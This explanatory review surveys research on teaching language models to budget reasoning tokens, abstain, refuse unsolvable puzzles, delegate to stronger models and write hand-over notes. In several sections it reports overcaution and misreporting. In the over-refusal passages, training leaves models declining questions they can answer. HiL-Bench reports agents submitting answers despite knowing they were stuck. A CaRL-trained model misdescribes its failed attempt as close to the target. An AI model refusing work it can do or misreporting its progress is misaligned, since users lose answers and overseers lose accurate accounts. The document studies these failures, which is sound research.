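Zhao, Qi and Sun (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, trained a model to divide the budget on its own. The model receives three mathematics problems at once and must answer them in order, in a single response, with 512 or 1,024 tokens in total. The researchers treat this as a knapsack problem in which each problem can receive different amounts of effort, the number of tokens needed and the results are uncertain, and earlier choices can't be undone.

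Before each problem, the model writes a cost level. Level 0 means up to 256 tokens, level 1 means 256 to 512, and higher levels mean more. It can then solve the problem or write "NA" and move on. Training has two stages:

1. The model learns from its own successful answers, which the researchers label with the cost level that matches their length. If it fails a problem on every attempt, the example it learns from is the highest level followed by "NA".
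2. Reinforcement learning on sets of three problems gives one point for each problem where the answer is right and the predicted level matches the tokens used. Generation stops when the budget runs out.

Writing "NA" earns nothing in the second stage, so it helps only by saving tokens for later problems.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model, and compared it with larger models without this training. In the "hard" tests, the harder problems come first. The maximum score is 3.

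| Model | Mixed order, 1,024 tokens | Mixed order, 512 tokens | Hard, 1,024 tokens | Hard, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, original | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| After stage 1 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| After both stages | 1.13 | 0.97 | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.41 | 0.65 | 1.27 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.33 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.49 |

The trained model beat both larger models with a budget of 512 tokens, but GPT-4o mini did better with 1,024, so the training doesn't make up for weaker mathematical ability when the budget is larger.

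Zhao and colleagues also gave the models the same problems with the easier ones first, to measure how much the order mattered. With 512 tokens, this raised the original model's score on the hard tests from 0.15 to 0.56, because it no longer used most of its budget before reaching the easier problems. After both stages, putting the easier problems first raised the score only from 0.93 to 1.08.

The score nearly doubled, from 0.56 to 1.08, even when the easier problems came first, which suggests that training taught the model to write shorter or better solutions as well as to allocate its budget better. The model may also have learned to recognize where a problem comes from. The tests mix GSM8K, MATH and AIME, and a model this small could do well by skipping anything that looks like AIME. Zhang and colleagues' classifier could have used a similar shortcut. A test on problems from a single source,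 with a wide range of difficulty, would show whether the model can judge how many tokens an individual problem needs.

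## Training models to decline what they cannot solve

ROI-Reasoning taught a small model to skip problems, but skipping helped there only because it saved tokens for later problems. Training can also reward a model directly for declining. This works only if the reward makes declining worthwhile, the model tries declining during training, and the training doesn't damage its ability to solve problems.

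### When abstaining pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns a, and a wrong answer loses w. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p)w on average. This is more than a when:

p > (a + w) / (1 + w)

| Right | Abstain | Wrong | Answer if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |
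| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 75% |

The first row is ordinary right-or-wrong grading. A wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, so abstaining can never do better than guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps explain why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. If two models have the same knowledge, but one answers "I don't know" when it is unsure and the other guesses, the one that guesses gets the higher score. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know".

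They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This is the formula above with a set to 0. (For a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 points, although the paper gives it as 2.)

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on factual questions, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B abstained on 6% of questions and Qwen2.5-7B on 33%. After training, neither abstained at all, as the formula predicts.

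### Futile reasoning

Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit: Diagnosing and Training LLMs to Abort Futile Reasoning*, studied reasoning that looks plausible but is wrong because the problem is too hard for the model. (A separate paper by Davidov and colleagues, on stopping rules, has the same main title.) Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a list of numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. It needs no outside knowledge, and longer lists make it harder.

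The researchers gave five open-weight models puzzles with three to eight numbers. Without a prompt that invited refusals, DeepSeek-V3.2 refused less than 1% of the time and the other four models never refused, even though Qwen3-8B got more than 65% of the eight-number puzzles wrong. When the prompt encouraged models to admit they couldn't solve a puzzle, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B refused more often, but GPT-OSS-120B still didn't.

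The researchers sorted the failures into three types:

- Specious reasoning made up 57% to 68% of failures. It looks coherent but contains an error. Asked to make 17 from 8, 12, 74, 88, 74, 67, 10 and 6, one model answered (67 − (8 × 6 + 12 / 6)) + (74 − 74) × (88 − 10). This equals 17 but uses the 6 twice. The model checked its answer and concluded that it had used every number once. There is a valid solution: (10 + 6 + 74 / 74) × (88 − 67 − 12 − 8).
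- Endless generation made up 30% to 40%. The model keeps proposing new combinations, in one example until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens.
- Repetition of the same steps fell from 13% of failures on the easiest puzzles to 2% on the hardest.

A token limit stops endless generation but does nothing about specious reasoning, which ends in a confident wrong answer.

Prompting for refusals also didn't make models good at choosing when to refuse. Guan and colleagues counted a puzzle as solvable for Qwen3-32B if the model got it right in more than half of its attempts. With the prompt, the model answered when it should have refused in 20% of cases and refused when it should have answered in 3.4%. Among the hardest puzzles, it refused only about 30% of those it couldn't solve and about 10% of those it could.

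### Turning failures into admissions

Guan and colleagues' training method, CaRL, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, so refusing pays when the chance of success is below 50%. That reward has little effect on a model that never refuses. Reinforcement learning compares a model's attempts at the same problem and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, so it can't reinforce a response that the model never gives. CaRL creates the missing refusals from failed attempts:

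1. The model makes 16 attempts at a puzzle.
2. For each wrong attempt, the software keeps the reasoning, removes the final answer and inserts "Sorry, I cannot solve this problem. Here is how far I got:".
3. The model adds a short summary of what it tried.
4. The rewritten attempt scores 0 and joins the original, which scores −1, in the training data.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and 12 are wrong. Adding the 12 rewritten attempts makes 28, with an average score of (4 − 12) / 28 = −0.29. The refusals score 0, which is above average, so training makes them more likely. If 12 were right and 4 wrong, the average would be (12 − 4) / 20 = 0.4, and training would make refusals less likely. When half of the attempts are right, the average is 0 and training pushes refusals in neither direction, which matches the threshold of 50%.

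The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on 3,000 Countdown puzzles, then tested the models on new Countdown puzzles and on 100 Sudokus, a type of puzzle the models hadn't trained on. "Reward only" uses the same points without the rewritten attempts. "Supervised" trains the model to imitate a fixed set of correct solutions and valid refusals.

| Model | Training | Countdown, right | Countdown, refused | Countdown, wrong | Sudoku, right | Sudoku, refused | Sudoku, wrong |
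|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 59.7% | 13.9% | 26.4% | 46.9% | 10.6% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reward only | 62.7% | 0.5% | 36.8% | 44.6% | 12.1% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Supervised | 59.1% | 35.2% | 5.7% | 0% | 95.3% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | CaRL | 61.0% | 37.2% | 1.8% | 46.3% | 36.6% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 63.3% | 7.9% | 28.9% | 50.8% | 18.6% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reward only | 68.2% | 24.6% | 7.2% | 48.4% | 14.0% | 37.6% |
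| Qwen3-14B | Supervised | 63.1% | 31.3% | 5.6% | 0% | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | CaRL | 67.3% | 32.5% | 0.3% | 44.9% | 38.9% | 16.3% |

(The untrained models refuse more here than in the earlier test. Guan and colleagues don't explain why, but a prompt that allowed refusals would account for it.)

The paper's main measure is the share of unsolved attempts that end in a wrong answer instead of a refusal. On Countdown, CaRL cut this share from 65.5% to 7.0% for the smaller model and from 78.6% to 1.0% for the larger. On Sudoku, the reported share fell from 89.4% to 43.0% for the smaller model and from 80.5% to 36.0% for the larger. Several of these figures don't match the paper's own counts, which give about 5% instead of 7.0% for the smaller model on Countdown, and falls from 80% to 32% and from 62% to 29% on Sudoku. By either calculation, the tendency to refuse transferred to Sudoku, but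 much more weakly.

After CaRL, the larger model solved 5.9 percentage points fewer Sudokus but also gave 14.4 points fewer wrong answers. That trade is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 0.4 times the benefit of a right one.

The supervised models refused at least 90% of the Sudokus and solved none, though they had done well on Countdown. Guan and colleagues take this as evidence that supervised training leads a model to memorize patterns, while reinforcement learning teaches it to recognize its limits. They may be right, but the supervised runs used a learning rate 80 times as high, so each update changed the model far more. I would want to see the same failure at a lower learning rate before attributing it to supervised training.

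CaRL's rewritten attempts contain all the failed reasoning, so they teach a model to report failure at the end of an attempt, not to stop sooner. Responses still became shorter. On eight-number puzzles, Qwen3-8B averaged 6,156 tokens after CaRL, compared with 7,042 after reward-only training and 9,133 after supervised training.

### A refusal on a solvable puzzle

In one of Guan and colleagues' examples, the task is to make 151 from 99, 68, 52, 37, 65, 8, 90 and 44. The original model repeatedly wrote headings such as "Final Correct Expression" above expressions that it then found to be wrong. The CaRL-trained model gave an expression equal to 89, then wrote that this wasn't 151 and that it couldn't solve the problem.

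The puzzle does have a solution:

(65 + 90) + (44 − 8 × (52 + 37)) / (99 + 68) = 155 − 668 / 167 = 151

The model was therefore right to report that its attempt had failed, but it would have been wrong to say that the puzzle had no solution. It also said its closest attempt had nearly reached the target, although the result, 89, was 62 short. Someone taking over the problem would learn very little from this summary. CaRL rewards a refusal without checking whether the summary is accurate.

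### Deciding before the attempt

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to read a question and decide, before starting on it, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger model.

To label the training questions, the researchers had the original model attempt each one five times. They labelled a mathematics question "solve" if at least one answer was right. They required three right answers for science questions, which were multiple-choice and so easier to get right by guessing.

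They compared four ways to train on these labels. In the three supervised methods, the model learned to write the label alone, after an explanation it had written itself, or after an explanation from a stronger model. The fourth method used reinforcement learning. The model wrote its own explanation and decision, and earned 1 point if the decision matched the label and −1 if it didn't.

As in CaRL, reinforcement learning was difficult because the Qwen models almost always chose to solve. Yang and colleagues therefore began training with only questions for which 16 tries produced a mix of solving and declining. Without this warm-up, Qwen3-8B chose to solve 484 of 490 test questions.

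The table shows their results averaged over six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The decision score is the mean of the F1 scores for the two choices, where 1 is perfect. "Ability kept" is accuracy after training as a share of accuracy before training.

| Training | Mathematics, decision score | Mathematics, ability kept | Science, decision score | Science, ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
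| None | 0.58 | 100% | 0.48 | 100% |
| Label only | 0.48 | 34% | 0.39 | 20% |
| Own explanation | 0.71 | 88% | 0.61 | 88% |
| Stronger model's explanation | 0.71 | 91% | 0.62 | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.82 | 101% | 0.64 | 102% |

Label-only training severely damaged most of the models. OLMo2-7B kept 2% of its mathematical ability, probably because it had practised answering hard questions with a single word and the habit spread to questions it should have worked through. Training on examples with explanations at least kept it writing out its reasoning. Reinforcement learning trains a model on text it produces itself, and Yang and colleagues also penalised moving away from the original model and used a learning rate one-tenth as high.

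Gentler supervised training avoids much of the damage. Two Qwen models kept 99% to 100% of their mathematical ability when training changed only a small set of added weights. But their decision scores were only 0.73 and 0.62, compared with 0.84 and 0.85 for reinforcement learning in the same test. So avoiding damage to the solver doesn't fully explain reinforcement learning's advantage. On science, reinforcement learning had only a small lead over supervised training with explanations, and it did slightly worse for the 14-billion-parameter model.

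### What the decisions are based on

The mathematics questions came from GSM8K, MATH and AIME, so a model could do well by recognizing a question's source. This shortcut had made Zhang and colleagues' classifiers look better than they were. Yang and colleagues checked for it by shuffling each model's decisions within each source. Qwen3-4B scored 0.51 before training and 0.80 after, or 0.70 with its decisions shuffled. About two-thirds of the improvement could therefore have come from solving the right proportion of questions from each source. The rest required distinguishing between questions from the same source.

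They also tested whether the decisions reflect the model's own ability or only general difficulty, which Moran and Whiting found to explain most predictions by models without this training. The test compared two Qwen models' decisions on 722 programming problems with each model's own success rates and with those of OLMoE, an unrelated model. After controlling for OLMoE's success, the decisions' correlation with the model's own success was 0.22 to 0.32. After controlling for the model's own success, their correlation with OLMoE's success was 0.04 to 0.09. This is fairly good evidence of model-specific judgment, although one small comparison model can't capture everything that makes a problem hard for language models in general.

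The decisions are useful for routing. In this test, a small model answered the mathematics questions it chose to solve and sent the rest to Qwen3-235B:

| Small model | Small model alone | Large model alone | Trained routing | Random routing, same number handed over | Questions handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60% | 86% | 73% | 65% | 96 of 490 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69% | 86% | 80% | 72% | 73 of 490 |

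Qwen3-4B closed about two-thirds of the gap to the large model by handing over 15% of the questions. Each decision took about 150 tokens.

A router also needs to estimate whether a larger model would do better. In a separate science test, the small model failed on 49% of questions. A larger model could solve only some of these, amounting to 30% of all questions. Both models failed on the other 19%, so handing those over would have wasted the larger model's tokens. Handing over is worthwhile only when q − p > k, where p is the small model's chance of success, q is the larger model's, and k is the penalty for calling the larger model. Yang and colleagues trained routers on that rule, and these did better than the other practical methods they tried.

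### The moving target

Training a model to judge which questions it can solve can also change its ability to solve them. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 questions, each question is labeled as solvable or not, and training teaches the model to reproduce the labels perfectly. If the same training reduces its ability to a fifth, as label-only training did on average in science, it can now solve only 12. It still attempts the same 60, so at least 48 of those decisions are wrong, even though they all match the old labels.

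Yang and colleagues observed this in Qwen3-4B over three rounds of label-only training on science. Agreement with the original labels kept rising, while agreement with fresh labels fell and accuracy collapsed. With reinforcement learning, both kinds of agreement rose. After reinforcement learning, 4.5% of the fresh labels differed from the originals, no more than the 5.4% expected from repeating the five attempts on an unchanged model.

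Labels can also become outdated when later training makes a model better at programming, because they still mark problems it can now solve as ones to decline. Tmax-9B's predictions fell slightly as its success rate rose, which shows that self-assessment doesn't update automatically. The safest remedy is to produce new labels after every significant change. CaRL avoids the problem during training because it bases rewards on the model's latest attempts.

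### When models refuse too much

The most serious objection to rewarding abstention is that models may stop answering questions they can answer. Gao and colleagues compared right-or-wrong grading with the 1, 0 and −1 scheme and with their own method, KARL. The last column is calculated from their results on factual questions.

| Model | Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Average points (1, 0, −1) |
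|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Right or wrong | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1, 0, −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Right or wrong | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% | −0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1, 0, −1 | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 0.07 |
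| Qwen2.5-7B | KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 0.02 |

Gao and colleagues describe the fixed scheme as an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of attempts contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always scores higher in these groups, so the model abstains more and more before it has learned to answer better. In one setting it eventually abstained on everything, and learning stopped because every attempt scored 0.

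The last column makes me less sure that all of this is a fault. Qwen abstained on 83% of questions after training with the fixed scheme, yet it earned more points than after KARL. A model that is right about a third of the time should abstain often if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns. If an operator finds 83% excessive, the penalty is the first thing to change.

Penalizing errors can, however, make a model decline questions it can answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, took 500 factual questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could answer and trained it with an error penalty on a mixture of easy and hard questions. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering those 500 fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right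 94% to 97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the collapse didn't happen.

Their explanation is that a model cannot adjust its willingness to answer each question separately, so penalties on hard questions make it less willing to answer in general. Once it rarely answers, it receives few rewards that could reverse the trend. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, but the effect of that penalty weakens at the same rate. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten training steps and recovered only after more than 6,000.

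According to Che and colleagues, this collapse happens only if answering every question would lose points on average. That may explain why the same scheme of 1, 0 and −1 failed for Gao and colleagues but not for Guan and colleagues. The untrained Llama was right on only 39% of the factual questions, while Qwen3-8B solved about 60% of the Countdown puzzles.

Che and colleagues also found that a larger penalty may not raise the threshold as the formula implies. Common training methods rescale the scores within each group of attempts. If one attempt in a group is an answer and the rest are abstentions, rescaling gives a wrong answer the same weight whether the penalty was 1 or 9. The threshold then moves to 50%, even if the designer intended 90%.

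### Ways to prevent over-refusal

If any attempt in a group is right, KARL treats the question as solvable and penalizes abstaining as much as a wrong answer. Otherwise it rewards abstaining. Training starts with a stage in which half of the questions use right-or-wrong grading, so that the model learns to answer before it learns to decline. When all of the questions in that stage used this grading, the model stopped abstaining altogether, and the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

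Other methods adjust the reward for abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) varies it with the success rate in each group of attempts. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) starts from one minus the success rate of an earlier version of the model on the question, then lowers the reward if the model refuses more than expected. That earlier success rate is measured before training, so it can become outdated.

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the operator applies a threshold only during use. The reported confidence earns 1 − (Y − c)² points, where c is the confidence and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This score isn't enough alone, because a model could earn full marks by answering everything wrongly with 0% confidence, while an honest model with a 30% chance of success would average only 0.79. A right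 answer must therefore earn more than 1 extra point.

With 2 extra points, the small model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and its confidence became better calibrated. This seems to me the most promising of the repairs, partly because an operator can change the threshold without retraining. But the researchers tested it on short factual questions, read the confidence from the model's activations, and didn't test whether a model can learn to state its confidence in words.

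### Less practice on hard problems

A model that declines a problem during training gets no practice at solving it. If it had learned early to refuse eight-number puzzles, it might never have found the methods that solve them.

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, Llama answered 56.3% of questions correctly after right-or-wrong training and 42.7% after KARL. Part of the drop comes from questions the model could still answer correctly but declines. Without KARL's second stage, which mainly turns wrong answers into abstentions, it answered 50.6% correctly. Forcing the fully trained model to answer every question, as Che and colleagues did, would show how much ability it had lost.

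The results on Countdown are mixed. Qwen3-8B solved 64.1% of problems after ordinary reinforcement learning with no credit for refusing, and 61.0% after CaRL. Qwen3-14B solved 56.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 67.3% after CaRL.

Training a model to decide when to delegate separately from training it to solve problems avoids the conflict. The model's decisions to delegate can also help select its training questions. Yang and colleagues used them to pick 2,500 medical questions from a pool of 50,000, leaving out those that looked far too easy or too hard. Qwen3-4B scored 57% after training on the selection, compared with 48% after training on the whole pool.

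### Small models, narrow tasks and missing budgets

All the models trained in these experiments have 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not hold for frontier models. The training tasks are also narrow, but some evidence suggests that the training transfers to other tasks. After training on Countdown alone, Qwen3-8B's score on GPQA fell only from 59.9% to 58.3%. The paper's combined score implies that the model refused about 19% of the questions and that its wrong answers fell from 40% to 23%. Yang and colleagues' models, trained on mathematics or science, also made better decisions about programming problems.

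The labels ignore the budget, which is a bigger limitation for this subject. Yang and colleagues ask in their prompt whether the model can solve the question, without mentioning a token limit. Nothing in this training teaches a model to decide differently with 1,000 tokens than with 30,000.

The label also depends on the number of attempts behind it. A mathematics question with a 20% success rate has a 67% chance of at least one right answer in five attempts, so it would usually get the label "solve". That label becomes more likely than not at a success rate of 13%. But an operator who allows one attempt, and loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, needs a 50% success rate to break even.

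Penalizing token use raises the threshold, as it does in Davidov and colleagues' stopping rule. If the tokens needed to finish an attempt carry a penalty of k points, the threshold becomes (a + w + k) / (1 + w). De Sabbata and colleagues penalized token use and CaRL gives credit for declining, but neither does both. A combined reward would also need p to be the chance of success within the remaining budget. Labels for that needn't take much compute, because the length of a finished attempt shows which token limits would have cut it off. The researcher could run each problem several times under a generous limit, calculate the success rate at each smaller limit, and state the limit in the training prompt.

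## Asking for help and handing problems over

When a model declines a problem, its user usually still needs an answer. A stronger system or a person may be able to give one, so the model can attempt the problem, ask for help, or decline. The best option depends on how likely the model and the helper each are to solve the problem, and on the resources each would use.

### Attempt, ask or decline

In this invented example, an attempt by a small model costs $0.10, a stronger system costs ten times as much, and a person's time costs $5. Their chances of success vary with the problem:

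| Problem | Small model | Stronger system | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Hard | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| Very hard | 5% | 20% | 70% |

A right answer is worth $10. The expected value of each option is $10 times the chance of success, minus the loss from a wrong answer times the chance of failure, minus the price. Declining is worth $0. These are the best options and their expected values:

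| Loss from a wrong answer | Routine | Hard | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Attempt ($9.40) | Stronger system ($7.00) | Person ($2.00) |
| $10 | Attempt ($8.90) | Stronger system ($5.00) | Decline ($0) |
| $50 | Stronger system ($7.80) | Person ($2.00) | Decline ($0) |

As wrong answers become more expensive, the routine problem goes to the stronger system and the hard one goes to the person. The very hard problem is worth a person's time only if a wrong answer costs less than about $6.70.

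Yang and colleagues' rule for handing over, q − p > k, leaves out the loss from a wrong answer. With that included, a helper is a better choice than an attempt when:

(q − p)(v + w) > k

As before, p and q are the model's and the helper's chances of success, and k is the helper's extra price. A right answer is worth v, and a wrong one loses w. On the routine problem, the stronger system raises the chance of success by three percentage points for an extra $0.90. That increase is worth $0.60 if a wrong answer loses $10, and $1.80 if it loses $50.

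The example assumes that everyone always gives an answer. A person who noticed their own failures and reported them would never lose the $50, so asking about the very hard problem would be worth $2 in every row. The example also assumes that nobody can check the small model's answer. If software can test it reliably, the model can try first and hand over only its failures. Each attempt costs $0.10 and saves $1 if it succeeds, so trying first is cheaper on average than going straight to the stronger system if the model has more than a 10% chance of succeeding.

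The same comparison applies during an attempt. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives a rule for handing a problem over as soon as continuing has a higher expected cost than deferring. In a small programming test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model passed problems to a 7-billion-parameter one. At equal cost, the rule worked better than waiting for the smaller model to complete its answer.

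### Taking the helper's weaknesses into account

A simple rule for declining looks only at the model's own confidence. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, argue that this is a mistake when someone else has to decide the cases that the model passes on. They call their alternative learning to defer. The two approaches minimize different totals:

declining: Σ [(1 − sᵢ)Mᵢ + sᵢγ]

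deferring: Σ [(1 − sᵢ)Mᵢ + sᵢ(Dᵢ + γ)]

The variable sᵢ is 1 if the model passes case i on and 0 if the model answers it. Mᵢ is the loss from the model's answer, Dᵢ is the loss from the other decision maker's answer, and γ is a fixed penalty for passing a case on. The approaches are equivalent if the other decision maker does equally well on every case.

Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma but is bad at recognizing the unpigmented kind. If the model is right on 60% of those cases and the doctor on only 50%, passing them to the doctor makes the diagnoses worse, however low the model's confidence is. The researchers tested their method with simulated decision makers, some biased and some inconsistent, and it improved the accuracy or fairness of the combined decisions.

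Learning to defer requires a record of how the helper performs on different kinds of problems. A language model's assessment of its own ability can't supply this record, even if the assessment is accurate.

### Asking when it can't pay

Language models often ask for help without properly weighing what they lose by asking. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0. Models could instead use an expert's answer for a stated deduction in points. At the largest deduction, even a right answer from the expert left the model with −0.5 points or less, so guessing was always better. The models still asked for help on 21% to 94% of questions.

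The seven models asked for help more often when they were less confident, but they largely ignored the expert's stated accuracy. When help was free, raising that accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by 42 to 72 percentage points. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 6. The models answered without reasoning first, which may have made their decisions worse.

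In a separate test on trivia questions, a simple rule outside the model compared the expected scores and chose whose answer to use. It earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own choices. A version that used only each model's average accuracy did at least as well, so the gain came from accounting for the penalty for getting help, not from knowing which questions were hard.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) studies decisions such as loan approvals, where the human's decision counts as correct by definition. This simplifies the rule. The AI should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of the human's time / cost of an error). If an error costs four times as much as the human's time, the threshold is 75%.

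Eight models were told how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and they differed widely in when they escalated. The accuracy at which a model would escalate half of the time was an estimated 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, so an operator who switched models could get very different behaviour from the same prompt. Stating the 4-to-1 cost ratio and allowing more reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions from 65% to 87%. A fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B got all but one borderline case right when the prompt gave it the accuracy, which left it only the arithmetic to do. Without that figure, it was right about 84% of the time.

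### Training a model to ask selectively

*MASH* (Gul, Cardie and Goyal, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to search an encyclopedia only when it needed to. A correct answer received a smaller reward if the model used more searches than necessary. In the strictest version, an answer that used a search received no reward if another attempt at the same question was correct without one.

On a set of factual questions, the model answered 36% from memory and searched for nearly all the rest. Its accuracy was about the same in both groups (57% and 56%), which suggests that it searched mostly when its memory wasn't enough. When trained with a milder penalty, the model searched on every question and was only 2.5 percentage points more accurate.

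The researchers then removed the search tool and counted each attempt to search as an abstention. The model abstained on 85% of the questions that the original model always got wrong and 19% of those it always got right. Training a model to ask for help can therefore also teach it when to decline.

The method failed when the helper always gave the right answer. Within 50 steps, the model in every training run was asking for help with every question. Answering familiar questions from memory would have earned a higher reward, but always asking is an easy strategy to find and already earns a high one. A small model trained alongside a very reliable large one could also learn to always ask.

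### Agents that quit and agents that ask

An agent working with real tools can do harm by continuing when it should stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with vague instructions and serious risks, such as granting someone access to a house. An AI judge scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Telling agents they could quit raised safety by 0.17 on average. Telling them they must quit in certain situations, such as when they couldn't rule out harm, raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

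Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks under the stronger instruction, yet its helpfulness score hardly changed. Bonagiri and colleagues infer that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. That is plausible for these tasks, which the benchmark's designers built to be ambiguous and risky. On ordinary tasks, an agent that quit so often would be of little use. The agents quit because of risk or missing information, not because they lacked compute.

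Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence from everyday use, covering about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reasons for stopping were to offer a choice between approaches (35%), to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%) and to clarify a vague request (13%). Anthropic lists five reasons, and none is that the task was too big. Complex tasks also involve more choices for the user, so the increase doesn't show that Claude knows when a task is beyond its abilities. Anthropic cautions that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments.

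A model can also notice that it is stuck and carry on. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from the company Scale AI, tests coding agents on tasks with missing or contradictory information that they discover only as they work. In 45% of what Scale AI calls Claude's alignment failures, Claude recognized that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. GPT models more often failed to notice the gap, and Gemini models asked questions that were too vague. Reinforcement learning improved a 32-billion-parameter model's questions and success rate, so this behaviour is at least partly trainable.

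Software rules can also trigger a request for help. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which several agents work on a mathematician's problem. In the paper's walkthrough, which illustrates the design and isn't a log of a real session, the agents try to bound the area of a sofa that can turn corners in both directions. The coding agent can't mark its search program as finished until the tests pass and a reviewing agent approves it. After repeated rejections, the coordinating agent tells the user that the search is "not efficient enough" and asks for a better way to rule out cases. The design doesn't depend on a model's confidence, because the request for help follows from work that repeatedly fails review.

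### What a hand-over should contain

Passing on everything can make the helper perform worse, even though it seems safe. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, switched from a cheap model to a stronger one partway through software repair tasks. They paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol. The costs below include the cheap model's work.

| What the stronger model received | Claude, solved | Claude, cost | GPT, solved | GPT, cost |
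|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript and edited files | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Cheap model's summary and edited files | 71.8% | $0.75 | 68.8% | $0.27 |
| Edited files only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
| Nothing (fresh start) | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |

Starting from scratch solved the most tasks with both pairs, and with Claude it cost little more than half as much as continuing from the full transcript. The solve rates in the last row are the stronger models' normal results, because a fresh start is an ordinary run. The switches came at preset points, whether or not the cheap model was struggling, so a hand-over triggered by real trouble might have different results. *AgentBaton* (2026) supports the preference for shorter hand-overs, reporting that when a weaker model handed over to a stronger one, a log file generally worked at least as well as the full context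 and usually cost much less.

Short notes lose information too, especially when each one summarizes the last. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, had models explore 56 small game worlds with hidden rules. In one setup, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played one round each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters. The eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had after four rounds.

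The rules all fit within 300 characters, so the length limit wasn't the main problem. Letting each writer read the full record of earlier rounds, instead of only the previous note, recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where it was greatest, even though the notes were no longer than before. Telling writers to list evidence or keep a structured ledger hardly helped. A system that might need to hand a problem over should therefore keep its full record and write each summary from that.

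The attempt to factor 2019^8 + 1 that ran out of tokens at 43 shows what a useful note could include:

- Method: divided the number by each odd prime in turn.
- Progress: found no factor among the twelve odd primes up to 41.
- Cost: 4,096 tokens, or about 340 per prime.
- Value of more budget: another 4,096 tokens would test about twelve more primes, but one of them may not be a factor.

The model was twelve primes short of the answer, 97, although it couldn't have known that. A stronger helper would probably learn most from the first line, because it shows that the model was using a slow method. The note should also give the reason for stopping, since a missing password, a lack of ideas and a shortage of tokens require different kinds of help.

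Software should fill in whatever it can measure in a handover, such as token counts and test results, because models' own summaries can be wrong. For example, the CaRL-trained model described 89 as close to its target of 151.

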